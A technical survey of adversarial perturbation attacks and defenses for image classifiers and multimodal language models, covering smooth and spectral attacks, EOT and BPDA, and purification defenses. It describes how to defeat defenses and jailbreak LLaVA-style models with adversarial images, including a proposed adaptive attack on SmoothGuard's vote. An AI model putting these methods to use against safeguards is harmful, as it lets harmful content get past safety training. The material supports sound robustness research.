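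Shifting the color of a whole image is the extreme case of a smooth perturbation. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini (2018) randomly shifted the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 images without changing their brightness. A state-of-the-art adversarially trained model classified only 8.6% of the resulting adversarial images correctly. Dabouei and colleagues object that such shifts produce blue apples and red lemons, which have lost the color that identified them.

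### Smoothing that follows the picture's edges

*Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) puts smoothing inside the Carlini-Wagner objective. The resulting perturbation is smooth only where the image is smooth, so it can change abruptly at the outline of a roof and look noisy in foliage, but it has to vary slowly across a clear sky.

They treat the pixels as a network in which each pixel has links to its neighbors, and a link is stronger when the two colors are similar. Write W for the table of link strengths, suitably normalized. To smooth an arbitrary pattern z, they solve

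(I − αW) s = (1 − α) z

for s and then rescale the result. With α = 0, s equals z. As α approaches 1, each pixel takes on something close to the average of the neighbors it resembles, so changes spread across the sky but hardly cross into the roof. Zhang and colleagues used α = 0.997 on ImageNet.

The attack then minimizes

λ ‖s(z)‖₂² + max( Z_y(x′) − maxᵢ≠y Zᵢ(x′) + m, 0 ), where x′ = clip(x + s(z))

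This is the unconstrained CW objective with a few changes. The weight λ multiplies the distance instead of the loss, so it acts as 1/c, and the margin m corresponds to κ. The optimizer adjusts z freely, and the model receives only the smoothed version. Because smoothing is linear, its gradient is easy to compute, and the same Adam search works.

On Inception v3, ordinary CW and smooth CW each fooled the model on 99% of images, at average distances of 4.91 and 3.00. Zhang and colleagues call this surprising, since they had added a constraint to the smooth version. Adding a constraint can't lower the minimum distance, because ordinary CW can reach any perturbation that the smooth version finds, so the ordinary search must have stopped before reaching its minimum. Zhang and colleagues' own L2 version of PGD reached 1.80, and Carlini and Wagner had reported 0.32 on the same architecture.

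The smooth attack was no better than ordinary CW at getting past defenses. On an Inception v3 trained on single-step attacks, the smooth version succeeded on 75% of images and ordinary CW on 95%. When Zhang and colleagues made the images on the undefended network and tested them on the adversarially trained one, 1% of the smooth images and 2% of the ordinary ones worked. A filter that blurs while preserving edges let through 68% of the smooth images and 82% of the ordinary ones, although the smooth perturbations were also smaller. This kind of smoothing makes a perturbation harder for people to see but doesn't confine it to low frequencies, so there's little reason to expect it to survive a filter.

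### Large smooth changes that come with a certificate

Randomized smoothing is a defense, despite its similar name to smoothing-based attacks. It smooths the classifier's output rather than the image. The defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

The method also provides a guarantee. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if a share p of the noisy copies gets the winning class, no image within an L2 distance of

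R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can get a different answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it. With σ = 0.5, a share of 84% gives a radius of about 0.5, and 99% gives 1.16. In practice, the defender estimates p from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound.

The certificate covers the neighborhood of the image that the defender receives. If an attacker has already moved the image further than R, the certificate may be perfectly correct and still protect a wrong answer. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, built the Shadow Attack to produce such images. For each candidate wrong class, it minimizes

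L(x + δ) + λ_c C(δ) + λ_tv TV(δ) + λ_s D(δ)

The loss L is the cross-entropy for the wrong class, averaged over 400 noisy copies so that most of them get the same wrong label. The total variation term, TV, penalizes differences between adjacent pixels, which makes the perturbation smooth. A uniform shift has no total variation, so C penalizes the average change in each color channel. D penalizes differences between the changes to red, green and blue, which favors lightening and darkening over changes of color. The attack doesn't limit the perturbation's norm.

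The table compares the average certified radius for unaltered pictures with the radius for misclassified Shadow Attack images.

| Dataset | σ | Unaltered pictures | Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
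| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, wrong labels received larger certified radii than correct ones. Ghiasi and colleagues claim this for their results in general, but their ImageNet figures at the two higher noise levels contradict it. To save computing time, they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes on ImageNet, and a fuller search might have found larger radii. A certificate would still be a poor sign that an ImageNet label is correct, since many altered images received one.

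These certificates also cover only very small perturbations. An L2 distance of 1.04 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 picture changes each color value by about 0.7 out of 255, which a soft shadow easily exceeds.

Later work did not need such large changes. *Certified but fooled breaking certified defenses with ghost certificates* concentrates the perturbation in selected image regions. On ImageNet, it produced imperceptible changes, and the resulting false certificates had larger radii than the certificates for the original class.

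### A spectral attack on multimodal models

The most recent frequency-based attack on multimodal language models doesn't make smooth perturbations, though its description could suggest otherwise. In *Forbid Your Attention*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) start from the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). They combined the phases of one picture with the amplitudes of another and asked four models what the result showed. In 86% to 89% of cases, the answer matched the picture that supplied the phases.

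Phase carries most of the information about edges and layout, so they attack there:

1. Rebuild the picture with its original phases but with every amplitude set to 1, which leaves mostly edges.
2. Run an edge detector and keep the strongest fifth of the pixels.
3. Optimize a perturbation inside those pixels, with an L∞ limit of 8/255, to make the model give a chosen answer.
4. Alternate with training an extra text prompt that steers the model back to the correct answer, so that the perturbation has to overcome it. The attacker drops this prompt afterwards.

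The resulting perturbation changes about 21% of the pixels, clustered around outlines. The table shows how often three attacks made Qwen2-VL, an open model, give the exact target answer on ImageNet pictures. APGD is the improved PGD from AutoAttack, and MABA is the earlier attack that remained most effective against the defenses.

| Defense | APGD | MABA | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
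| Frequency filtering | 43.7% | 60.7% | 76.2% |
| Random transformations | 44.2% | 61.6% | 74.8% |
| Consistency check on the image tokens | 42.1% | 60.1% | 72.5% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 41.8% | 59.8% | 73.6% |
| Purification | 48.3% | 64.4% | 83.7% |

Frequency filtering stopped the new attack on about one in seven of the images where it had worked before, compared with about three in ten for APGD. Liu and colleagues infer that their attack doesn't depend on high-frequency artifacts that a filter could remove. They call the first four of these "adaptive defenses", but they don't describe optimizing the attack through any of them. An attack optimized that way could do better still.

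The baselines look weak. APGD achieved an exact match on LLaVA-1.5 for only 60.2% of ImageNet images at 8/255, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues' long targeted attack had succeeded on every image at 2/255. Restricting the perturbation to the edge regions raised success on Qwen2-VL from 51.0% to 78.2%, although the unrestricted attack could have made all the same changes. As with smooth CW, the gain shows that the restriction guided a short search and that the unrestricted search had fallen well short of what it could achieve.

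Another reason for caution is that, for four of the six open models, the attack's three scores on the ImageNet and DALLE datasets are identical to the last digit. Separate experiments would be unlikely to produce such matches. The broad result that an edge-based perturbation can survive filtering is plausible, but small differences in these tables mean little.

### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency by nature?

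*Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, which proposes a frequency-based defense for CLIP, presents evidence against using low-frequency attacks. Its experiments show that CLIP's loss gradients extend well into the middle and high frequencies. Perturbations restricted to the lowest frequencies barely changed the image embedding at limits under 4/255. A low-frequency attack needed about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255, and at that size it left visible waves across the image. The gradient that increased the loss also consistently pointed away from the gradient that would have kept the perturbation smooth.

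For undefended CLIP under an L∞ limit, this is good evidence that attacks will drift toward high frequencies. The drift depends on both the model and how the attack measures perturbation size. CLIP is more sensitive to fine patterns than to smooth ones, and the L∞ norm is the same for both at equal amplitude, so an efficient attack uses the fine ones. An attack that also penalizes roughness will favor smoother patterns. On ResNet-101, SmoothFool's perturbations had only about twice the L2 norm of DeepFool's and hardly any high-frequency energy.

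Smooth noise can also make the search for adversarial examples more successful. Brunner and colleagues studied attackers who see only the model's final label and have to try random changes. Against an undefended Inception v3, with a chosen target class and a limit of 15,000 queries, drawing those changes from Perlin noise, a cloudy low-frequency pattern used in computer graphics, raised the success rate from 33% to 57%. They conclude that Perlin noise contains a higher concentration of adversarial directions than independent noise on every pixel. They allowed large perturbations, with an L2 distance of up to 25.89, equivalent to changing every color value by about 13/255.

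Adversarial training may also contribute. If its attacks drift toward high frequencies, the model is trained on few low-frequency examples and may stay weak to them. Sharma and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for their ImageNet results; another is that low-frequency robustness is harder to achieve. In SmoothFool's training experiment, protection faded as the test perturbations became smoother than the training ones, which fits the first explanation.

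Fine-tuned CLIP hasn't shown the same weakness, at least to tiny perturbations. In Cui and colleagues' tests at 1/255, blurring the gradient, as TI-FGSM does, made the attack weaker than plain PGD on all four fine-tuned models. But Sharma and colleagues found their effect at 16/255, and a smooth change of only 1/255 hardly alters a picture. A more informative test would compare a low-frequency mask with an ordinary attack on fine-tuned CLIP, with both limited to 8/255 and then 16/255.

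The main argument against allowing limits that large is that people can see the changes. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations were visible at 16/255 when n was 128 or less, though the content of the images was still clear. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) describes an attack on image captioning that alters only the middle frequencies, because low-frequency changes were too easy to see. This objection is sound if the attacker has to hide the change from someone who knows the original. Even then, a gradual darkening can pass for a shadow, as Dabouei and colleagues point out.

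Removing high frequencies is a weak defense even against ordinary attacks. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, a plain low-pass filter raised CLIP's average accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from about 1% to 34.5% but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 63.6% to 56.7%. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, accuracy with the filter was 30.8% on general object datasets and 8.2% on fine-grained ones such as car models and flower species. Ordinary perturbations evidently keep enough strength at lower frequencies to still work on most images after filtering.

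## How are attacks made to survive blurring, resizing and compression?

Images rarely reach a model unchanged. Websites compress them, and the model's own software crops and resizes them to a fixed size. Each step can weaken a perturbation computed on the original, so defenders have also tried adding such steps on purpose, often at random. Attackers respond by including these steps in their search for a perturbation.

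### Why processing can undo an attack

Attacks that minimize distance produce the most fragile images. In the linear example, where the true class leads by 3 − 2s, suppose the CW attack with κ = 0 stops just past the boundary, at s = 1.51. The wrong class then leads by only 0.02. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every color value changes that lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the model classifies the image correctly again 46% of the time. With κ = 1, the attack stops at s = 2, where the wrong class leads by 1, and the same noise almost never restores the correct classification.

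PGD images often lie further past the decision boundary, but they depend on an exact pattern of pixels. Halving an image's width and height by averaging 2×2 blocks erases a checkerboard perturbation. Cropping an image and enlarging it blends each pixel with its neighbors, so the perturbation no longer lines up with the gradients that produced it.

JPEG compression converts each block of 8 by 8 pixels into DCT weights and rounds every weight to a multiple of a step size, which is usually larger for finer patterns. With a step of 10, a weight of 37 becomes 40. If a perturbation raises the weight to 38.5, it still becomes 40, and the change disappears. A weight of 44 also becomes 40, but raising it by 1.5 to 45.5 makes it round to 50. Compression can therefore erase a small change or make it several times larger.

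Random transformations can also mask gradients, since each draw may require a different change to the image. Robust accuracy can then look high because the attacker ignored the transformation or because the search followed gradients that were mostly noise. In both cases, adversarial images that work on nearly every draw may still exist.

### Averaging over the transformations

Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced in 2017, looks for a single perturbation that works on average over everything the defense might do. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses it against randomized defenses. The attacker knows the model's weights and the distribution T of transformations, but not which transformation the defense will draw. The bounded version is:

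maximize E[ L(t(x + δ), y) ] over t drawn from T, such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For the unconstrained CW attack, the attacker replaces the margin loss with its average over T and leaves the distance term alone.

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. At each step, the attacker draws n transformations and computes:

ĝₙ = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ L(tᵢ(x + δ), y)

This estimate is correct on average for any n. If the draws are independent, its variance is the variance of a single draw divided by n. The typical error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

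Suppose that the average gradient for one color value is 1 and that gradients from single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 5. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, which is right 58% of the time with one draw, 84% with the average of 25 draws, and 98% with the average of 100. Errors also partly cancel over many steps. With one draw per step, a ten-step attack takes on average 1.6 more steps in the right direction than in the wrong one, with a standard deviation of about 3. Over 100 steps, the average surplus is 16, with a standard deviation of 10. A short attack with one draw per step can therefore fail against a defense that offers no real protection.

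EOT's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. An attack that takes 100 steps and samples 100 random transformations at each step needs 10,000 forward and backward passes for a single image, and in LLaVA every pass includes a language model with seven billion parameters.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* tested two defenses that transform images before an ImageNet classifier sees them. The first, by Xie and colleagues, resized and padded each image at random. The second, by Guo and colleagues, used steps such as cropping and JPEG compression. Accuracy fell to 0% for both, with changes to the image limited to about 8/255 per color value for the first defense and a root-mean-square change of about 1.3/255 for the second. The attacks also had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class on each of 1,000 images, which is harder than causing any error.

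Some of the protection from a random transformation can be real. Fewer perturbations work on many versions of a picture than on a single version, and there may be none within ε that work on many. A well-run EOT attack measures how much protection remains.

### Steps with no useful gradient

EOT needs a usable gradient through each transformation. Blurring, added noise and most kinds of resizing provide one, but JPEG's rounding of frequency coefficients doesn't. A small change to a coefficient usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the derivative is zero except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist.

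Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps the real step when computing the model's output and substitutes a smooth function only when computing the gradient. If the processing g leaves a picture nearly unchanged, the simplest substitute is the identity, whose derivative is 1. This is the straight-through version. For a current image x̂, it gives:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

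The attacker compresses the current image, computes the gradient at the compressed version and applies the step to the uncompressed one. In the JPEG example, suppose a larger weight would help the attack. The true derivative at 44 is zero, so it gives no direction. Steps that use the substitute derivative raise the weight until it passes 45 and the compressed value jumps to 50.

It would be simpler to use the substitute when computing the model's output too, but in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* this did not work at all against one defense and was many times less effective against another. BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because every gradient is slightly wrong. If JPEG compression is applied at a random quality setting, an attacker can combine the two methods, using BPDA to estimate the gradient at each sampled setting and EOT to average the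 gradients across settings.

### One blurred gradient instead of many shifted copies

For small shifts of the picture, Dong and colleagues proposed a much cheaper approximation in 2019. Their translation-invariant attack, the TI-FGSM of AGFT's attack list, starts from the average loss over shifted copies. Write Tᵢⱼ for a shift of i pixels across and j pixels down, and wᵢⱼ for its weight, with all the weights adding up to one. The attacker wants to increase:

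Σ wᵢⱼ L(Tᵢⱼ(x), y)

By the chain rule, each copy contributes the gradient at the shifted picture, moved back into place:

Σ wᵢⱼ T₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ( ∇L at Tᵢⱼ(x) )

Shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction give 225 copies and require 225 gradients. Dong and colleagues assume that the gradient hardly changes when the picture moves slightly. Each term can then use g, the gradient at the original picture:

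Σ wᵢⱼ T₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ(g) = W ∗ g

Adding up weighted, shifted copies of one array is a convolution, so the attack can compute one gradient and blur it with W, a 15-by-15 smoothing filter made of the weights, instead of computing 225 gradients. It then moves each pixel according to the sign of the blurred gradient. Neighboring pixels mostly get the same sign, so the perturbation is smooth.

The assumption is doubtful. If shifting a picture never changed the model's loss, the gradient would shift with the picture. Shifting it back would give exactly g for every copy, so the true average would be g, unblurred. The blur appears only if the gradient stays in place while the picture moves. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases. For instance, many of CLIP's image encoders cut the picture into a fixed grid of square patches, so a small shift changes what each patch contains. The attack may work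 more because its perturbations are smooth than because of the averaging that motivated it.

If a defense blurs its input with a symmetric filter h, the exact gradient of the loss with respect to the unblurred image is h ∗ ∇L, with ∇L computed at the blurred image. TI-FGSM uses almost the same formula but computes ∇L at the unblurred image.

DI-FGSM, by Xie and colleagues, randomly resizes and pads the picture with some probability at each step, and otherwise leaves it alone, before computing the gradient. This is EOT with one draw per step, so the averaging happens over the whole attack. It takes no more computation than PGD and requires no assumption about how gradients move. It also covers changes of scale, which shifts cannot reproduce.

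Both attacks aim mainly at transfer between models, because a perturbation that survives many transformations is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one model. Their weak results in Cui and colleagues' tests are to be expected, since those tests added no transformations. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples With Adversarial Transformations* (2021) criticizes such attacks for fixing the transformations in advance. Its attack first trains a network to find the image changes that most effectively disable a perturbation, then looks for perturbations that survive them. EOT would instead optimize a perturbation's average effect over a chosen list of transformations.

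### Images that become adversarial only after processing

Processing can also turn a harmless file into an adversarial image. *CAA Toward Camouflaged and Transferable Adversarial Examples* describes images that remain "dormant" until image scaling or JPEG compression activates them. Until then, the image is supposed to look ordinary to people and to get ordinary features and the right label from a model. Common software for running neural networks, including TensorFlow and PyTorch, contains both triggers, so the victim's own system sets off the attack.

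Some scaling methods make it easy for an attack to survive resizing. Suppose a program shrinks a picture from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping every fourth pixel in each direction. An attacker can then control the model's entire image input by changing only the pixels that are kept, about 6% of the picture. Averaging each 4×4 block instead would shrink those changes to a sixteenth of their size. JPEG's rounding can also trigger an attack by enlarging a change, for example from 1.5 to 10.

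A detector that inspects the uploaded file can therefore miss an image that later fools the model. It has to check the exact pixel values the model receives, after the same software has scaled the image in the same way. Compression added as a defense could even trigger the attack. The attacker presumably has to know or guess the scaling method and final size, but the default settings of popular software narrow the options.

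Researchers usually perturb images for CLIP after resizing them. The robust accuracy they measure therefore applies to a camouflaged file only if its processed version stays within ε of the processed original.

### Random noise in front of LLaVA

Malik, Naseer and Khan (*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, 2026) added Gaussian or uniform noise to images before passing them to an undefended LLaVA-1.5. They used 500 images from each of two captioning and four question-answering datasets, with an L∞ limit of 8/255. Their stronger attack first runs 100 steps of APGD, the improved PGD from AutoAttack, against several reference answers. It then attacks any images that withstood this stage, using more precise arithmetic.

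The table gives average scores without the noise, both on clean images and under this attack. AdvXLCLIP-L is an image encoder that learned from adversarial images throughout its training on web-scale image and text data. FARE here is a version retrained at 4/255.

| Image encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
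| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Malik and colleagues report that, with noise, the undefended model's performance under attack rose from near zero to levels comparable with the robust models, while its clean performance stayed largely intact. "Comparable" is imprecise here, since the robust models' caption scores under attack range from 13.0 to 43.5.

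Some of these results come from attackers who had the model's weights and gradients but didn't know about the noise. Malik and colleagues also tested an attacker who did know. They added EOT to the attack, averaging the loss over several noisy views and choosing a noise range that covered the defense's range. The defense still improved robustness. This is much better evidence than a test in which the attacker doesn't know about the defense, but Malik and colleagues caution that the gains don't extend to fully adaptive attackers with complete access. They present the noise as a practical defense only against attackers who lack that access.

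It's hard to distinguish sharply between those two attackers. Noise is added to the picture, so gradients pass through it unchanged and BPDA is unnecessary. An EOT attack with enough draws is already the natural adaptive attack. It could still be strengthened with more views, more steps and noise that matches the defense's level instead of covering a range. Malik and colleagues describe the number of views only as "multiple", and too few would leave the gradient noisy. The result shows that one transformation-aware attack failed to remove the benefit, but it doesn't establish how much of the benefit is real.

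They attribute the improvement to adversarial images occupying an unstable region of CLIP's feature space, from which noise pushes them back toward the clean picture. As they increased the noise, the cosine similarity between an adversarial image's features and those of its clean counterpart rose from 0.53 to 0.71. For their adversarially trained model, it was already about 0.95 and hardly changed. But this instability is partly a property of the images the attack found. EOT searches for images whose effect survives noise, so the measurement doesn't rule out stable adversarial images.

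The strength of the attack affected other results too. FARE's average caption score at 8/255 fell from 39.0 under a single run of APGD to 13.0 under the stronger attack. Earlier work reported that rewording the prompt, for example by warning the model that the picture might be altered, made undefended models more robust, but Malik and colleagues found only marginal gains under the stronger attack.

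Stronger transformations also lower performance on unattacked images. The next table shows how much COCO caption scores for these images fell between the mildest and most severe of five levels of ordinary image damage.

| Damage | Original CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| Defocus blur | 27% | 61% | 47% |
| Pixelation | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 3% |

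Blur reduces the robust encoders' performance far more than the original CLIP's, so a defender can't assume that adding a strong blur to a robust model is harmless. These drops were measured against mildly damaged images, so the drop from clean images could be larger.

Malik and colleagues also ran CW and "sC&W", presumably the smooth CW attack from *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, on their adversarially trained LLaVA. This is a rare test of a smooth attack on a multimodal language model. At 8/255, the results were consistent with those under APGD. However, they averaged each attack's score with the clean score, which halves any difference between the attacks. Smooth CW's smoothing also follows the picture's edges, so the test provides little evidence about low-frequency perturbations.

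### SmoothGuard's vote over noisy copies

The defense in *SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes nine copies of a picture, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each, and has the model answer the question for each copy and for the original. A second network turns the ten answers into embeddings, and a clustering algorithm splits them into two groups. SmoothGuard returns the answer closest to the center of the larger group.

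Su and colleagues tested whether this defense stops jailbreaks, in which an attacker gets a model to produce content that its safety training should prevent. For each model, they paired harmful requests from the MM-SafetyBench dataset with the same adversarial image, made in advance, and used the safety classifier LlamaGuard to judge the answers. Across seven categories of request, the defense reduced the attack's average success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 41.4% to 23.5%. The rate fell from 51.3% to 16.9% for fraud, but only from 54.1% to 45.9% for sexual content. On Qwen2.5-VL, the average fell from 3.5% to 1.8%, but this is a poor test of the defense because the attack nearly always failed without it.

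The attack image was fixed before the defense was applied, and Su and colleagues report no attack optimized through the noise or the vote. They also don't report how often the models complied when the same requests came with an ordinary picture, so we can't tell how much of the original 41.4% was due to the adversarial image. Nor can we tell whether the noise removed the image's effect or simply changed how LLaVA responds to harmful requests.

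On a subset of the requests, adding noise lowered the attack success rate from 58.8% without the defense to 30.9% at a noise level of 0.1 and about 26% at 0.3. Noise above 0.3 did not lower it further. Accuracy on ordinary questions was highest between 0.1 and 0.2 and declined gradually above 0.3.

Voting reinforces whichever answer is more common. If each of ten copies independently has a 30% chance of producing the harmful answer, six or more do so only 5% of the time, but this rises to 85% if the chance per copy is 70%. An adaptive attacker could probably succeed by using EOT to raise the success rate on noisy copies above one half, without needing a gradient through the clustering. The vote would then favor the harmful answer. Ghiasi and colleagues used a similar attack on image classifiers, averaging the loss over 400 noisy copies. Until someone tries this on SmoothGuard, its results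 don't show whether it resists an attacker who knows about it.

The guarantee behind randomized smoothing would add little with only nine noisy copies, even if the answers were fixed labels. If all nine agreed, we could be 95% confident only that at least 72% of all possible noisy copies would give the same answer. With noise of 0.1, this certifies an L2 radius of about 0.06. By comparison, changing every color value of LLaVA's 336-by-336 input by just 1/255 gives an L2 distance of 2.3.

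## Does cleaning the image with a diffusion model stop smooth attacks?

SmoothGuard gives the model noisy copies of a picture. Diffusion purification also adds noise, but then uses a generative model to remove the noise and, ideally, the adversarial perturbation with it. Many researchers regarded DiffPure, the best-known version, as robust even to attackers with full access to the model. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue that this reputation came from faulty tests and that smooth perturbations defeat the defense almost completely. Their experiments use plain image classifiers.

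### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns pictures into noise. DiffPure uses it as follows.

1. Add noise to the input up to a chosen time t*, where time 0 is the untouched picture and time 1 is almost pure noise.
2. Go back to time 0 in many small steps. At each step, a neural network estimates which change would make the noisy picture more like a natural one, and the program makes part of that change and adds a little fresh noise.
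3. Give the result to the classifier.

The first step has a simple formula, with z for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1:

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

The number α falls from 1 toward 0 as t* grows. DiffPure uses t* = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet. With the usual noise schedule, these values make α about 0.90 and 0.79. Relative to the image, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43/255 on CIFAR-10 and 66/255 on ImageNet. The usual L∞ limits for attacks on these datasets are 8/255 and 4/255, so the noise is much larger than the perturbation at any single pixel.

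Gaussian noise affects all spatial frequencies equally, so it hides a checkerboard and a uniform shift equally well if they have the same L2 norm. The diffusion model then removes the noise by estimating which patterns belong to the picture. Photographs have most of their content at low frequencies, so the model preserves smooth patterns better than fine ones. If photographs vary with variance S in some pattern and the noise has variance N, the best linear denoiser keeps a share S/(S + N) of that pattern. It keeps 99% when S is 100 times N, as it might be for a broad gradient, but only 9% when S is a tenth of N, as it might be for fine texture. A perturbation made of the same patterns shrinks by the same factors. Diffusion models are not linear, but they also have to separate image content from noise, and they treat a smooth perturbation as part of the scene.

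The theoretical case for purification has the same gap. For an ideal diffusion model, the probability that input x comes out as picture x̂ is proportional to:

p(x̂) · exp( −α ‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − α)) )

Here p(x̂) is the probability density of x̂ among natural pictures, and the second factor favors pictures close to the input. A photograph covered in adversarial static is very unlikely to occur naturally, so the purifier should return something cleaner. But a slightly darkened photograph is about as likely to occur naturally as the original, so the formula gives no reason to expect the purifier to undo the darkening.

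### Steering the purifier

Kassis and colleagues also object that real purifiers are not ideal. A neural network does the denoising, and an attacker can exploit its errors. An adaptive attack tries to raise the average probability of a wrong answer, which one can write as a sum over paths, where a path is one complete sequence of random denoising steps:

Q(x) = Σ Pr(path | x) · Pr(wrong answer | picture at the end of the path)

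The second factor depends only on the purified picture. The attacker's input appears only in the first factor, so changing the input can raise Q only by making bad paths more likely. Suppose purification turns an image into one of three pictures, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the classifier gets only the third wrong. The attacker cannot change how the classifier labels any of the three, but can alter the input until the third comes out most often.

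The input and the random numbers drawn along the way completely determine each path, so Q is also an average over those random numbers. This avoids computing how the path probabilities change, which would be hard. Q's gradient is the average of the gradients computed through the whole purifier, which expectation over transformation already estimates. Kassis and colleagues conclude that an ordinary adaptive attack makes the diffusion model itself produce adversarial pictures, so attackers need no special techniques.

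The proof supports a narrower claim than this conclusion. It describes the attack as optimizing the network's weights, but the weights stay fixed and only the input changes. The same identity holds for any random, differentiable step in front of a classifier, including plain added noise. The identity shows that the attack follows the right gradient, but only experiments can show how far the attack can get within a given limit.

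### Errors in earlier gradients

Purifying a CIFAR-10 image takes DiffPure 100 denoising steps, and the information needed to differentiate through all of them at once does not fit in a GPU's memory. Earlier attackers either approximated the gradient or used checkpointing, which stores only the intermediate pictures and recomputes each step on the way back. Checkpointing gives exact gradients only if the recomputed steps match the original ones. Kassis and colleagues found several faults in earlier evaluations:

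- **Too few random draws.** Attackers commonly averaged 10 to 20 purifications per gradient, but the estimates kept improving up to about 64.
- **Mismatched times.** A popular software library rounds the time variable slightly differently from ordinary code. On a test image with DiffPure's standard settings, this made an error as large as the correct gradient. Kassis and colleagues think several earlier attacks probably had this problem.
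- **Missing influences.** GDMP, a second purifier, uses the original input to guide every denoising step. Earlier attacks ignored that influence, and on a test image the resulting error dwarfed the correct gradient.
- **Mismatched step sizes.** The code for DiffHammer, an attack designed for purifiers, denoised in small steps but computed gradients as if the steps had been twice as large.

Their software, DiffGrad, corrects these faults. The table compares a CIFAR-10 classifier's robust accuracy under DiffGrad and under earlier attacks, with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and one purification of the final image.

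| How the attacker computed the gradient | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the purifier | – | 90.1% |
| Backward pass differentiable approximation | – | 75.6% |
| Adjoint method (an approximation used by DiffPure's creators) | 70.6% | – |
| Exact gradients, another group's code | 62.1% | – |
| Surrogate with fewer denoising steps | 48.3% | 24.5% |
| DiffAttack | 46.9% | – |
| DiffGrad | 48.1% | 19.5% |

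DiffAttack adds a loss at every denoising step to divert the image from its normal denoising path. In this test, DiffGrad used only ten attack steps, while some of the other attacks used as many as 100, and its lead over the best approximations was small or absent. The large errors were in the earliest evaluations, which overstated DiffPure's robustness by more than 20 points.

### One purification or many

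All the figures in that table come from purifying the final image once. Suppose an adversarial image leads to a wrong answer in 20% of purifications. The attack would fail a single test 80% of the time, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Spam filters and phishing detectors often allow repeated attempts.

DiffHammer had already proposed a stricter rule, under which an attack succeeds if any of several purified copies fools the classifier. Kassis and colleagues adopt this rule, but also propose that the defender purify many copies and return the most common label, so an attacker has to get most of the copies misclassified. On CIFAR-10, purifying 128 copies took about 27 seconds on one high-end GPU, compared with about five seconds for a single copy.

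The stricter rule somewhat exaggerates the damage. Kassis and colleagues measure clean accuracy on one purified copy but count an attacked image as wrong if any of ten copies fails. Measured this way, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.1% to 17.2%. If every clean image had the same 11% chance of failing on each copy, the ten-copy rule would count only 31% of them as correct without any attack. Failures probably concentrate on a few difficult images, so the real baseline is likely much higher than 31%, though still below 89.1%. Majority voting avoids the problem because it applies the same rule to clean and attacked images.

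With a majority vote over ten purified copies of each image, ordinary AutoAttack with corrected gradients left DiffPure with 39.5% accuracy and GDMP with 16.8%. Attacks built for purifiers did not clearly improve on this once they also had correct gradients. DiffAttack left DiffPure with 39.5% and GDMP with 14.5%, while DiffHammer left them with 38.3% and 25.4%. On an ImageNet classifier behind DiffPure, DiffAttack was weaker than AutoAttack, leaving 42.2% accuracy compared with 32.8%. These results support the claim that attacks on purifiers don't need special techniques.

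Voting therefore protects against norm-bounded attacks, though much less than the original papers claimed. Kassis and colleagues attribute the remaining robustness to randomness. An ordinary perturbation changes individual pixels by large, unrelated amounts, and the purifier's noise weakens its effect on most paths.

### The low-frequency attack

Kassis and colleagues adapted UnMarker, their group's earlier method for removing watermarks from images, to make changes that work on most paths. It passes the image through a chain of small filters whose weights the attack can adjust.

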